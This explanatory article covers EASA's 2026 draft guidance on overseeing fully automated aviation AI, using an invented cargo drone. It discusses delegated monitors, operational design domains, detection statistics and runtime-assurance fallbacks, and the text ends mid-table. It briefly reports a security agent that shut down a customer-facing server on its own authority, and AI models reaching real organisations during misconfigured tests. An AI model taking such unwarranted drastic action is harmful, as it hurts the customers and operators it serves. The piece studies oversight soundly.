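# Emulated oversight: supervising advanced automation without a human who watches it

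## What emulated oversight means

Emulated oversight means supervising an automated system without a human who watches it continuously, by having something else do that watching. The term is not an established one. In June 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published non-binding draft guidance for AI systems with full authority to make decisions and carry them out. The draft describes two ways of overseeing such systems. In remote oversight, a human at a distance steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, no human takes part, and a second, independent system watches the first.

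A cargo drone flying to a landing pad at the edge of a town might lose its radio link, so that the pilot on the ground can no longer see its camera picture or send it commands. If the camera then picks up people on the pad, the AI on board has to find somewhere else to land, and no human can approve or veto its choice. This example is invented, but both parts of it appear in EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency's plan for regulating AI. The roadmap lists spotting members of the public on a planned landing site among the things AI could do for drones in an emergency, and it gives a lost communication and control link as an example of how human oversight might disappear. Passenger aircraft raise the same problem. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong asks how an air taxi that can calculate routes would get the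 authority to choose a new one in mid-air.

In the drone example the human drops out by accident. EASA's draft also covers operations that start, by design, without one.

### Three jobs

An overseer has three jobs. The first is to observe where the drone is and what is on the pad. The second is to judge whether what is happening is acceptable, which here means deciding whether the pad is unsafe, or whether the field the AI has picked instead is worse. The third is to intervene by sending the drone elsewhere or ordering it down at once. Under direct monitoring, one human does all three, following the system's behaviour as it happens and able to step in at any moment.

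EASA's draft would have machines do some or all of this work. In remote oversight, which is part of Level 3A, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, Level 3B, no human takes part during the operation, and an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a watchful human. These definitions come from *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog's summary of the foreword and introduction to EASA's 239-page paper, which has the exact wording. EASA's own announcement of the draft (EASA, 2026) confirms the outline and foresees new types of operation in which the user is either at a distance or "not present."

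| Job | Direct monitoring | Remote oversight (3A) | Delegated oversight (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | A human, continuously | The system | The operational oversight system |
| Judge | A human | The system decides whether to raise an alert; a human then decides what to do | The operational oversight system |
| Intervene | A human, at any moment | A human at a distance, after an alert | The operational oversight system |

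Remote oversight differs from ordinary supervision in more than distance, because it splits the job of judging in two. The system first decides whether a situation deserves attention, and the human then decides what to do about it, so human judgement reaches only the cases that the system has flagged. If the drone's software mistakes the people on the pad for shadows, it sends no alert, and even an attentive pilot with a good link does nothing while the drone lands. Remote oversight therefore counts as emulated oversight, even though it includes a human, because a machine has taken over the watching.

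In the blog's wording, "the system" alerts the person, which could mean the AI itself or a separate monitor. The difference matters because an AI that has misread the pad won't detect its own mistake, so it won't send an alert. A separate monitor with its own sensor might catch the mistake.

Delegated oversight settles that point in principle, because it requires the overseer to be independent. But the second system must then do everything that leads up to the alert, as well as everything the remote pilot would have done after it. For a drone, intervening would probably mean triggering a fallback, the simpler and safer behaviour a system switches to when something goes wrong, such as landing at once at a spot chosen before take-off.

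The word "emulate" can describe two quite different goals. The modest one is a system that catches a declared list of failures, such as the drone leaving its corridor, the battery being too low to reach the pad, or something moving on the ground below. The larger one is a system that would notice whatever an attentive person would, including things nobody thought to list, such as a crowd forming in the next street that will reach the pad in two minutes. Engineers can write requirements for the modest version, but it is much less clear how anyone would specify or test the larger one.

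EASA's general approach points towards the modest reading. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the agency accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a system that learns or reasons, because there are too many possible inputs. It therefore limits the uncertainty by having the developer declare an operational domain, meaning the conditions the system is built for, and put safeguards around it. Both forms of emulated oversight work within declared limits like these, so a human or automatic overseer can check the system against them, in addition to its general duty to watch for trouble.

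Under both arrangements, people are still involved in the rest of the system's life. When EASA first sorted AI applications into levels, its software expert Guillaume Soudain said that full oversight of the design phase was mandatory at every level and that "none of these cases will fully escape human oversight" (Aviation Week, *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*). People can also oversee a system across many operations once it is in service. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for describing oversight by its technology, personnel and setting, gives an example from air traffic control. Experienced controllers keep testing the AI's performance, compare notes between sectors to find recurring errors, and decide in which situations to use the AI. Engineers trace the causes of the problems that controllers report and turn them into technical specifications.

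This slower kind of oversight can get a bad system repaired or withdrawn, but it cannot help with a drone that is already flying over a town. When EASA writes of a human who is "not present", it is referring only to real-time oversight.

### EASA's levels

EASA sorts AI applications by the relationship between the system and its human end user, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller. In a paper for a September meeting of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) briefly defines four levels. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* adds the sub-levels from the June draft.

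- Level 0: the AI gathers and analyses information in the background. It has no direct contact with an end user and no link to a decision. EASA's name for this is "non-decisional information automation"; the blog has "low automation".
- Level 1, assistance: a person deals with the AI directly and still makes every decision. At 1A the AI sharpens what the person perceives, and at 1B it helps the person choose a decision or an action. Software that points out approaching traffic to a pilot is an example.
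- Level 2, cooperation or collaboration: the AI can select and carry out actions automatically, while the human keeps full control and can override it at any moment. At 2A the AI works towards the human's goal. At 2B, which EASA also calls human-AI teaming, the two share a goal and a common picture of the situation. EASA's 2023 plan has the example of a virtual co-controller that helps to detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft.
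- Level 3, advanced automation: the AI has full authority to make decisions and carry them out, with limited or no human intervention in real time. At 3A a human safeguards it from a distance and can step in when alerted. At 3B no human is involved during the operation.

Level 0 is a fairly recent addition; EASA's 2023 chart of the levels started at Level 1.

At Level 2, according to Aviation Week, the human monitors the system and can intervene in every decision it makes. Direct monitoring therefore ends at the step from 2B to 3A, and responsibility becomes harder to assign. At 2B the human is still predominantly responsible. For Level 3, EASA has so far given the Asia-Pacific authorities questions to ask applicants about who remains responsible for the decision or action and whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. It also warns that simply placing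 a human "in the loop" is not enough.

The scale is based on the human's role, so the same aircraft can operate at different levels. Suppose the cargo drone's software can pick a landing site and fly there by itself. If a pilot follows the camera picture and can overrule every choice, the operation looks like Level 2. If the pilot does something else until an alarm sounds, it looks like 3A, and with no pilot at all it is 3B. The landing software can be the same in all three cases, but the rest of the arrangement must be able to do more as the pilot does less.

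A system's level does not measure how dangerous it is. A Level 1 system that advises a crew in an emergency could be more dangerous than a Level 3 system that sorts maintenance records. EASA accounts for danger separately, through an assurance level that reflects how much damage a failure could cause. Aircraft makers call this the development assurance level, and providers of air traffic services use a software assurance level. Both scales together determine how closely a system is scrutinised. A drone that picks its own landing site above open moorland and one that does so above a town could both be Level 3B and still need very different evidence.

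### How Level 3 changed its meaning

The labels 3A and 3B predate the idea of delegated oversight and used to divide Level 3 differently. In Aviation Week's account from about 2021, 3A was "overridable", meaning that the human supervised the system without taking part in every decision and could override it when safety or security required. 3B was "nonoverridable", meaning that the human was out of the loop and could not intervene. EASA kept that division in its 2023 plan, though it expected to adapt Level 3 further when it wrote the guidance.

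The June 2026 draft, as the blog summarises it, draws the line according to whether a human is available to be called. The change is substantive, because whether a human can override a system depends on whether the controls include a working command, not on whether anyone will notice when to use it. A drone could be fully overridable while its pilot was out of the room. The new definitions focus first on how the need to intervene is detected, which is by an alert at 3A and by a separate system at 3B.

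The change to 3B is more fundamental. In 2023 EASA's example of a non-overridable action was one taken "to support safety upon loss of human oversight", which it illustrated with the drone with the broken link. On that reading, 3B looked at least partly like an emergency that a well-built aircraft should survive until somebody restored contact, though the same document's timetable described it simply as automation without human oversight. In the 2026 draft, the absence of a human is planned, and the operational oversight system takes the human's place. According to the blog, EASA also intends this arrangement to count as human oversight under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

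EASA has moved a related part of its framework, "AI safety risk mitigation", in the same direction. In 2023 this heading covered the risk that remains when nobody can fully inspect how an AI reaches its results. In the new draft, according to the blog, it covers managing the dangers of advanced automation that runs with little or no direct human oversight.

A 3B drone with a working link could still have a stop command that someone on the ground can use, even if nobody is assigned to watch for a reason to use it. Operations without a human overseer may therefore differ a good deal in how easily a human could take on that role.

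### What status the proposal has

EASA published the draft on 3 June 2026 as Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI, and took comments until 12 August. A concept paper lets companies see where the regulator is heading years before anything becomes mandatory. EASA states that the draft "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". Issue 2, published in March 2024, covered Levels 1 and 2, so the 2026 draft is EASA's first attempt at guidance for Level 3. David Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, place Issue 03 in a consolidation phase that runs from 2024 to 2027.

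The text closest to becoming law is NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment that EASA published on 10 November 2025 with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It covers only Levels 1 and 2, a range that Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* describes as basic assistance to human-AI teaming. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and carry this general framework into the rules for each aviation domain. That would not in itself extend the framework to Level 3, for which EASA had only the draft concept paper when the consultation closed.

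By 10 September 2026 the process had not moved much further. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the NPA had closed in March and that EASA's rulemaking system still listed the NPA as awaiting responses. That week EASA held its annual AI conference in Cologne. The programme included updates on the Concept Paper and the rulemaking (EASA, 2026), and a closing panel on the benefits and risks of advanced automation (Ryan, 2026). The 2025 agenda had already included a panel called "Human oversight in Level 3 AI", with participants from Boeing, Airbus, Rolls-Royce and two research institutions.

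EASA also wants to know what the public will accept. Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*, a Romanian press report from July 2026, describes a planned survey with five scenarios, including the automatic safe landing of drones. EASA plans to ask whether operators must be able to intervene at any moment. In a 2024 and 2025 survey, aviation professionals accepted AI for analysis and assistance, but when automated systems make important decisions, they wanted clear rules on responsibility and a way for humans to intervene. EASA has stressed that public approval will not decide whether a system is authorised.

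If EASA's forecasts are right, airline passengers will not encounter any of this soon. EASA has pushed those forecasts back considerably in a few years. In about 2021, on industry's advice, it expected large commercial aircraft to fly with a single pilot by 2030 and fully autonomously by 2035. By 2023, it expected Levels 3A and 3B between 2035 and 2050, and autonomy itself, which it treats as a further step, most probably later. EASA (2024) then told the Asia-Pacific authorities that it did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050, given the current state of AI technology.

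That last forecast deserves some caution. It rests on the AI of 2024, and EASA's 2026 paper for the same series of meetings gives no date, saying only that AI may support more advanced automation "in the longer term". The forecast also concerns commercial aviation. EASA noted in 2023 that the drone industry was pushing to reach the last step sooner, so the first test of delegated oversight is more likely to be a cargo drone than an airliner.

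### Four answers

People who accept that a machine may have full authority can still disagree about what should watch it, and others reject the premise. Their positions come down to four:

- An automatic monitor can stand in for the human, as long as the limits are tight enough that a machine can check what needs checking.
- A human on call is enough, because most of an operation needs nobody's attention and an alert can bring a person in for the part that does.
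- A human must stay present and keep final authority, since the worst situations tend to be ones that no designer listed.
- Such oversight is human in name only: a person who sees nothing and decides nothing during the operation is not overseeing it.

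## The operational limits, and whether systems notice leaving them

A pilot watching the cargo drone's camera feed can decide that something looks wrong without naming a broken rule. An automatic overseer cannot do this, and neither can software that decides when to call a pilot, so both need limits written down before take-off and a way to detect when the drone has crossed one.

Some of these limits concern external conditions, such as wind, fog, traffic or the number of people below. Others concern the system's own actions, including how fast and how high it flies, which area it enters and which controls it may operate. A third group caps how long it stays in the air, how many deliveries it makes between inspections, or how many drones share one remote pilot.

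An automatic monitor can enforce some of these limits better than others. The drone controls its own height, so a monitor can stop it from climbing before it reaches the ceiling. Nobody controls the wind, so the monitor can only measure it and land the drone. Counting deliveries is easiest, and a cap of ten between inspections limits the damage from a fault that no other limit covers, even when nobody knows what is going wrong.

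Limits on authority are also easy to check. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the 2024 issue of its concept paper, separates all the tasks that an AI could receive (the "allocation scheme") from those it has at a given moment (the "allocation pattern"). In EASA's example, an AI that manages altitude can use the flaps, the thrust and the autopilot, but no function unrelated to altitude. During the cruise it might manage only speed, and during the initial climb it might also manage the flaps and ailerons. A command to anything outside the scheme always breaks the limit, so a monitor can block it without assessing the situation.

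### Why EASA wants a declared domain

Engineers normally write requirements for a whole aircraft, break them down into requirements for each system and then for each piece of software, and test the result against them. An inspector can then trace a line of code back to the requirement behind it. EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that this method may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learned from data. The drone's software, for example, learned from images to recognise a person on a landing pad from 40 metres up, without anyone writing a rule for what that person looks like.

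The June 2026 draft therefore uses the declared domain as a "proxy" for tracing, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. The developer can't show which rule produced an output, but can show that the system produced it in conditions it had been prepared for. This is weaker evidence than tracing because it establishes only that the software was in the kind of situation where it usually does well, not why it did what it did.

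EASA describes the domain in two layers. The operational domain (OD) covers the whole AI-based system. Aviation engineers already record the conditions an aircraft is meant for, and the OD makes this practice more formal. The operational design domain (ODD) covers only the part that contains the learned model, in much finer detail. For the cargo drone, the OD might specify daylight, visibility above three kilometres and wind below ten metres per second. The ODD would have to cover what reaches the camera, including the angle of the sun, the blur from vibration, the colour of the pad and the number of pixels a person takes up.

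Developers use the ODD to choose training data and later to monitor the data the system receives in operation. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, argue that it must contain distributions as well as ranges, so that developers know how often a condition such as light snow occurs and not only that it may occur. With ranges alone, three snowy pictures in a set of 100,000 would count as covering snow.

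EASA's objectives also require developers to trace the ODD's parameters back to the corresponding ones in the OD, where these exist. If the OD allows flight until sunset, the ODD should include low sun and long shadows. Werner and colleagues point out that EASA doesn't say how to do this, and they propose a set of tables and a sequence of steps. They tried these on pyCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data. The resulting ODD was more detailed than earlier ones for the same task, which makes gaps easier to spot but doesn't prove there are none.

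### The road version

Carmakers developed the idea first, and they use the words differently. On roads, the ODD covers the whole driving system, so it corresponds to EASA's OD. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) uses "operational domain" for the broader set of conditions that contains a vehicle's ODD, so "inside its OD" could mean different things in the two industries.

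The usual definition of a road vehicle's operational design domain, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes, covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and also traffic or road features that must be present or absent. A motorway system might need lane markings and a barrier between the carriageways. If roadworks have removed the markings, the car is outside its domain even though it is still on the motorway. Something has to detect that the markings are missing, and detecting a missing feature can be harder than detecting an unwanted one.

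When a vehicle can no longer meet the requirements that follow from its ODD, a fallback has to begin. The vehicle either continues with reduced abilities or moves to a "minimal risk condition", for instance by stopping at the roadside. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance* lists a system limitation and a failure as possible causes. For example, heavy rain can take a fully working vehicle outside its ODD, as can a failed sensor in clear weather.

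Engineers used to treat the ODD mainly as a description of where a company could deploy its vehicles. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes a shift towards using it during driving, so that a monitor can detect an approaching limit and restrict what the vehicle does before it becomes unsafe. For example, a car could slow down as fog thickens, before its cameras become useless. The review also cites 2024 work by Lee and colleagues, which found that when and how a car stops after a fault affects safety. A fallback therefore needs its own limits and testing, because a car that stops as instructed can still create a new danger if it stops in the fast lane.

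Werner and colleagues note that researchers have adapted the approach for ships and railways, and that their own group and others are now adapting it for aircraft. Drones already had their own version, based on physical space.

### The drone's nested volumes

European drone operators can assess the risk of a flight with SORA, the specific operations risk assessment. An international group of aviation authorities called JARUS developed it. The method places several volumes inside one another:

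- The flight geography is the space in which the operator plans to fly.
- The contingency volume surrounds it and leaves room to correct a deviation. Together the two make up the operational volume.
- The ground risk buffer is a strip of ground beyond the operational volume, where a drone that has got out might come down.

If a gust pushes the cargo drone out of its planned corridor, the drone enters the contingency volume, where it has room to turn back. If it leaves that volume too, the operator has lost control of the operation, and the drone should come down before it passes the outer edge of the buffer. The designers assume that the drone will sometimes leave the corridor, and they set the corridor's boundary where crossing it does no harm.

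EASA's *AMC and GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2023), its guidance on complying with the EU's drone rules, sets requirements for staying within these boundaries. Under basic containment, no "probable" failure, meaning one that engineers expect at least once in an item's working life, may take the drone outside the operational volume. Stricter requirements apply if, for example, the neighbouring area contains a gathering of people that the drone has no approval to fly over. The chance of leaving the operational volume should then be below one in 10,000 per flight hour, and no single failure should take the drone beyond the ground risk buffer.

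Software whose errors could directly take the drone past that buffer should also follow a recognised development standard. Werner and colleagues explain that the existing aviation standards don't suit learned software, so the simplest way to comply would be to keep the AI out of the containment function. A conventional program can compare the drone's satellite position with a boundary on a map, and the AI could choose any landing site inside that boundary.

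SORA is less exact about weather. One of its safety objectives is that the conditions for safe flight are "defined, measurable and adhered to", with more robust evidence for riskier operations. Another is that the remote crew is trained to recognise and avoid dangerous conditions. Level 3B has no such crew, so a machine would have to meet that objective as well.

SORA accepts several sources of information about the people below a drone, none of which depend on its camera. The source required depends on how much assurance the operator claims. At the medium level, the operator can use a map of average population for the time of the flight, based on census data, for example. For a local operation such as city deliveries, the operator also submits the route to a body such as the city police, which can check the claim that few people are at risk. At the high level, the operator needs a near-real-time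 map from a source such as mobile phone data.

### Limits for one delivery flight

The table below applies these ideas to the cargo drone. The figures are invented, and a real operator would have many more entries.

| Limit | Kind | What checks it | Response when the drone crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind below 10 metres per second | Condition | Airspeed sensor and satellite positioning | Land at the nearest site chosen before take-off |
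| Nobody within 15 metres of the pad | Condition | Camera with a learned detector; thermal camera | Hold position for a minute, then go to another pad |
| Stay inside the planned corridor | Action | Two satellite receivers | Turn back; if that fails, stop the motors and open the parachute over the ground risk buffer |
| No higher than 120 metres above the ground | Action | Barometer and laser altimeter | Descend |
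| No more than 25 minutes in the air | Time | Clock, backed up by the battery gauge | Divert to the closest available site |
| No event planned beside the pad | Condition | No sensor; somebody has to ask the town | None in flight, because nothing on board can detect the change |

Simple instruments can check four of the five measurable limits. The fifth, the limit on people near the pad, relies on a learned detector, and learned software was the reason for wanting an overseer. The thermal camera helps because it only has to detect something warm, though this means it will also stop the delivery for a dog.

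The last row is a different problem because the camera can detect a street market once people are setting up stalls, but it can't show in the morning that the town has approved one for the afternoon. Under SORA, the operator gets this kind of information by talking to the police before the flight. An automatic overseer would depend on that conversation just as much.

### What the list leaves out

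*SecODD* (2026) addresses the same problem in software by adapting the road ODD to AI agents that defend computer networks. In its illustrative scenario, an agent sees many files being renamed on an important server, which can be a sign of ransomware. The agent cuts the server off from the network, ends the users' sessions and freezes the account responsible. But the renaming was part of a bulk data migration that the company had approved, and the agent has taken down a service that customers were using.

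The agent had detected the file changes correctly, but its declared ODD had no entry for planned migrations. *SecODD* attributes this gap partly to the company that deployed the agent, for not passing on its schedule of changes, and partly to the supplier and the infrastructure provider. It proposes that the agent drop to a lower level of authority whenever information about planned changes is missing, have two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates anything, and lose its authority to act alone if it keeps raising false alarms about the same kind of important system.

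The fix for missing information would work for the drone too. No sensor can establish that nobody has planned an event, but a computer can easily check whether the town has answered that morning's enquiry and keep the drone on the ground if it hasn't. This lets the system check for a condition it can't measure directly, as long as somebody has realised that the condition matters.

People can also believe that a limit is in force when it isn't. In July 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

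EASA's guidance expects developers to show that the ODD is complete, as Stefani and colleagues (2026) explain in work on aircraft collision avoidance. Completeness can mean that the data covers every condition the ODD lists. Developers can check this by counting, although five parameters with four ranges each already give 1,024 combinations, and ten give more than a million. Completeness can also mean that the list itself leaves nothing out. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* accepts that nobody can list every driving situation, and sets the aim of covering all the essential scenarios in the original design.

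The other meaning is that the list itself contains everything that matters. Werner and colleagues use this meaning in the preprint of their paper (2025), where a domain is complete only if it includes every safety-relevant attribute. They propose to start from scenery, environment and moving objects, and they doubt that one classification could serve all of aviation. A good classification helps engineers think of things they might otherwise forget. But they cannot measure the list's completeness by counting, because any missing attribute is by definition not on it. For example, a developer could test a thousand combinations of wind, light and pad colour and never consider a street market.

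*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with camera-based landing, raises the more fundamental objection that developers mostly use machine learning because they have no full specification of the domain and can use examples instead. Asking them for a complete ODD therefore looks like asking for the specification they don't have.

I think that objection is only partly right, because describing conditions is easier than describing behaviour. An engineer can write "daylight, no snow, a marked pad" without being able to write down how to recognise a person. The objection is much stronger for the ODD, where the engineer has to specify which patterns of light and blur the model can handle.

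### Whether the system notices

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists several common mistakes about oversight. Two of them are assuming that automated systems will stay within the conditions their designers expected, and assuming that a system will hand control to a human when it meets an unusual case.

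The EDPS challenges the first assumption by noting that a self-driving car may depend on road markings that are missing, damaged or deliberately altered. It also cites the fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky, and attributes the failure to unusual lighting and an obstacle that was rare in the training data. It would be odd for a carmaker to exclude bright skies or trucks from a car's domain. The danger came from the combination, which a monitor that checked weather and road type separately would have been unlikely to flag.

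The second assumption can fail in two ways. First, a system may not detect that a case is unusual. The EDPS cites Babylon Health's symptom checker, which the British healthcare regulator found had missed serious conditions such as heart attacks. Second, a system may calculate that it is very uncertain but carry on because nobody connected high uncertainty to any action. This failure is much easier to repair, because engineers can set an uncertainty threshold that triggers a fallback.

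The EDPS wants systems to detect such cases and alert a person. Its example is software that assesses welfare claims, which should flag income records that conflict with the applicant's declaration, as well as "undocumented hardship". A program can compare two income figures, but it is hard to see how it would find hardship that appears in no document unless somebody asks the applicant. The same difficulty arises with the drone and the street market.

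Engineers have two main tools for detecting the cases that do show up in the data. An ODD monitor compares measurements with the declared limits, such as wind speed with the permitted maximum. An out-of-distribution detector compares the model's inputs with its training data. It can flag a snowy picture without a rule about snow, if the picture looks different enough from the training pictures.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) shows why a system may need both. The paper distinguishes the real world, the operational design domain (ODD) within it, and the developers' approximate model of the ODD. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. Other inputs lie inside the ODD, but the model covers them badly because the developers had trouble collecting the data or building the model.

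For the cargo drone, three flights show the difference:

- Fog closes in and visibility falls below the declared minimum. A visibility sensor can catch this, and the ODD monitor ends the flight.
- Light snow covers the pad. The limits allow it, so the ODD monitor does nothing, but the training set had few snowy pads. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might raise an alarm.
- On an ordinary sunny day, the camera delivers a picture like thousands of others, and the model misreads a person as a shadow. Neither tool has anything to detect.

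The last flight is the hardest case for delegated oversight. The drone hasn't left its limits, so better detection of exits wouldn't help. Only a separate check of the answer, such as the thermal camera, could help.

Even when a system has left its limits, the two tools may place the boundary differently. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* notes that the limits of the whole system don't always match the limits of the data that matter to a learned model. Three kilometres of visibility may be a sensible minimum for a pilot, but the model may cope well at two kilometres in flat light and badly at five with the sun behind the pad. A monitor that enforces the three-kilometre minimum perfectly will then stop some flights the model could handle and allow some that it handles badly.

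*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) addresses this mismatch by reversing the usual order. Most developers declare the ODD first and then try to make the model work within it. The researchers instead look for the conditions in which an existing object detector works reliably, and derive a readable ODD from those. They use fuzzy rules, in which a condition can be true to a degree, so a scene can be "fairly dark" rather than simply dark or light. The learned rules also serve as a monitor while the car is driving, and the researchers compare them with other monitors, including decision trees and neural networks.

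The advantage is that a safety engineer can read and question the limit. An engineer who saw that the detector was reliable "except at dusk on wet roads" could check whether that made sense and collect more data. But the method still depends on the dataset it learns from. If no picture shows a white truck against a bright sky, the rules will not be reliable for that case.

### How much testing a claim needs

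The value of a monitor depends on two numbers. The miss rate is the share of real exits that it fails to detect, and the false-alarm rate is how often it reports an exit that hasn't happened. A developer can push the miss rate close to zero by making the monitor very sensitive, or the false-alarm rate close to zero by making it very insensitive, so either number is of little use without the other.

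Suppose a company claims that its monitor misses fewer than 1% of exits. It stages 300 exits and the monitor catches them all. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the monitor would catch each exit with probability 0.99, and all 300 with probability

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

A monitor that misses 1% of exits would therefore pass only about one time in twenty, so the company can claim a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, if a monitor misses none of *n* exits, the company can claim a miss rate below about 3/*n* with the same confidence. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 exits with no misses.

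If the monitor misses one exit, the company would need 473 exits, with no further misses, to support the same 1% claim. The monitor also has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% meets the requirement, but it would catch all 300 exits only 22% of the time.

The exits have to be independent. A camera that films at 30 frames per second collects 300 foggy pictures in ten seconds, but these count as one test because they all show the same patch of fog. The result also applies only to the kinds of exit tested. The company learns nothing about low sun from 300 encounters with fog, so five separate limits would need about 1,500 exits if each had to meet the 1% mark. Running more trials doesn't cover a condition that nobody thought to stage.

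EASA's containment figure is a rate below one departure per 10,000 flight hours. To support that rate with flight data alone, an operator would need about 30,000 hours without a departure, which would take ten drones, each flying eight hours a day, a little over a year. EASA also accepts analysis as evidence, which is reasonable for a geographical boundary because engineers can work out how a receiver or a motor fails and what happens next. Such analysis is much harder for a camera that has to recognise an unfamiliar scene.

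Simulation can produce thousands of exits from the operational limits overnight, and it may be the only way to produce them in dangerous conditions. The value of these tests depends on whether simulated fog affects the monitor as real fog does. Under EASA's drone guidance, applicants who use simulation as evidence that they have reduced the risk to people on the ground have to justify that the simulated environment is valid.

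### Narrower limits, and what they cost

The engineers reply to the EDPS that nobody has to rely on either assumption. If a system might leave its expected conditions, the developer can narrow those conditions until simple instruments can check them. The developer can also make the system fall back at the first sign of doubt, since it might fail to recognise an unusual case. The two sides are close on this point, because the EDPS itself asks for guardrails that halt or modify a system's actions in conditions it can't handle.

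Narrowing the limits works mainly by creating a margin. Suppose the drone can cope with wind of 14 metres per second, and the operator declares a limit of 10. The difference of 4 metres per second leaves room for a monitor that reacts late or measures the wind slightly wrong. The contingency volume provides the same kind of margin in distance.

However, the drone will cross a limit of 10 more often than a limit of 14, so there will be more exits to detect and more fallbacks, each of which carries some risk. Narrowing the limits also helps less with conditions that have no scale, such as something important that the list has omitted. The best available option for those is to fly where fewer things can happen, such as over open moorland instead of a town.

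Monitoring reduces availability, the share of time in which the system does its job. Suppose ten of 1,000 flights leave the declared limits, and a monitor misses 1% of exits and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe flights. It will catch almost all of the ten exits, but it will also interrupt about 50 of the 990 safe flights, so five out of every six alarms will be false. Across a fleet, this could mean many unnecessary calls to remote pilots or, if each alarm lands the drone, about 50 undelivered parcels for every 1,000 flights.

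A second detector shifts the balance in a direction that depends on how the developer combines the two. The figures below assume that both detectors have the rates just given and that their errors are independent, which is a generous assumption.

| Rule for starting the fallback | Exits missed | Safe flights interrupted, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1% | About 50 |
| Both detectors must agree | About 2% | 2 or 3 |
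| Either detector is enough | 0.01% | About 97 |

*SecODD* recommends that both signs be present before an agent isolates a server, which makes sense because a false alarm that cuts off an important server does immediate harm. For the drone, landing early at a prepared site does little harm and flying into a crowd does a great deal, so either detector should be enough to trigger a landing, even though the operator would lose almost one safe flight in ten.

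This favours cautious limits wherever a safe and easy fallback exists. A delivery drone over farmland can land almost anywhere, so its operator can tolerate frequent false alarms. An air taxi carrying passengers over a city on a low battery has no harmless way to stop, and every false alarm sends it towards an unnecessary emergency landing. Its developer would need better sensors or a better model to reduce both false alarms and missed warnings, because moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other.

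## The case for an automatic monitor in the human's place

Engineers who would replace the watching human with an automatic monitor concede that nobody can show that the cargo drone's landing software will read every camera picture correctly. They argue that such proof is unnecessary as long as a much simpler system can stop the drone before it does something unacceptable, whatever the AI commands. A program that compares the drone's position with a line on a map is short enough to test thoroughly, and it works just as well at the end of a night shift as at the start.

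Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. An automatic monitor hands control from an unproven function to a proven fallback before the drone breaks a safety limit. In *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace (2020) accepts that a learned component "may still contain surprises" and relies on the surrounding design to keep those surprises from affecting safety.

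EASA applies similar reasoning to the AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. Qualification is a formal check that a tool is fit for safety-related work. In its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA says a tool may not need qualification if its users fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without verifying it this way, the tool needs qualification that matches the risk.

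The engineers can also point out that nobody has proven that the human is reliable. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the main aviation standard on runtime assurance, includes the example of a system that steers an aircraft away from the ground. The pilot is the unproven function in that example. A licence is evidence of competence, but a licensed pilot can still become disoriented or pass out.

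### From Simplex to an aviation standard

The design is older than its use with AI. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first proposed it, under the name Simplex, as a safe way to test complicated new controllers and to update control software while a system was running. They could try a fast but unreliable controller because a simple one was ready to take over.

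An ordinary backup is often a copy of the main system, so it has the same design errors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that such shared errors are common in learned components. Three copies of the drone's detector, all trained on the same pictures, would probably mistake the same person for a shadow. Simplex pairs two different controllers, and the safe one doesn't have to do the other's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to the design. The drone's fallback only has to stop and land, not deliver a parcel, so engineers have a realistic chance of proving that it works.

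ASTM turned the idea into a standard for unmanned aircraft with *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017). The 2021 revision adds that the method may suit parts of crewed aircraft and ground systems. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who explained the reasoning behind the revision, included staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration, the German Aerospace Center and Boeing, so interest in the idea isn't limited to companies that sell AI.

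Those companies have a commercial reason to like it. Under the ASTM standard, a developer can modify the unproven function after certification with few changes to the approval. The drone company could retrain its detector every winter without proving the boundary monitor again. It could also use car parts with a long service record, or software whose source code it can't obtain.

### What each part does

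ASTM divides the design into five parts. The drone in the table is the invented one from the earlier sections.

| Part | ASTM's name | In the cargo drone | Proven beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
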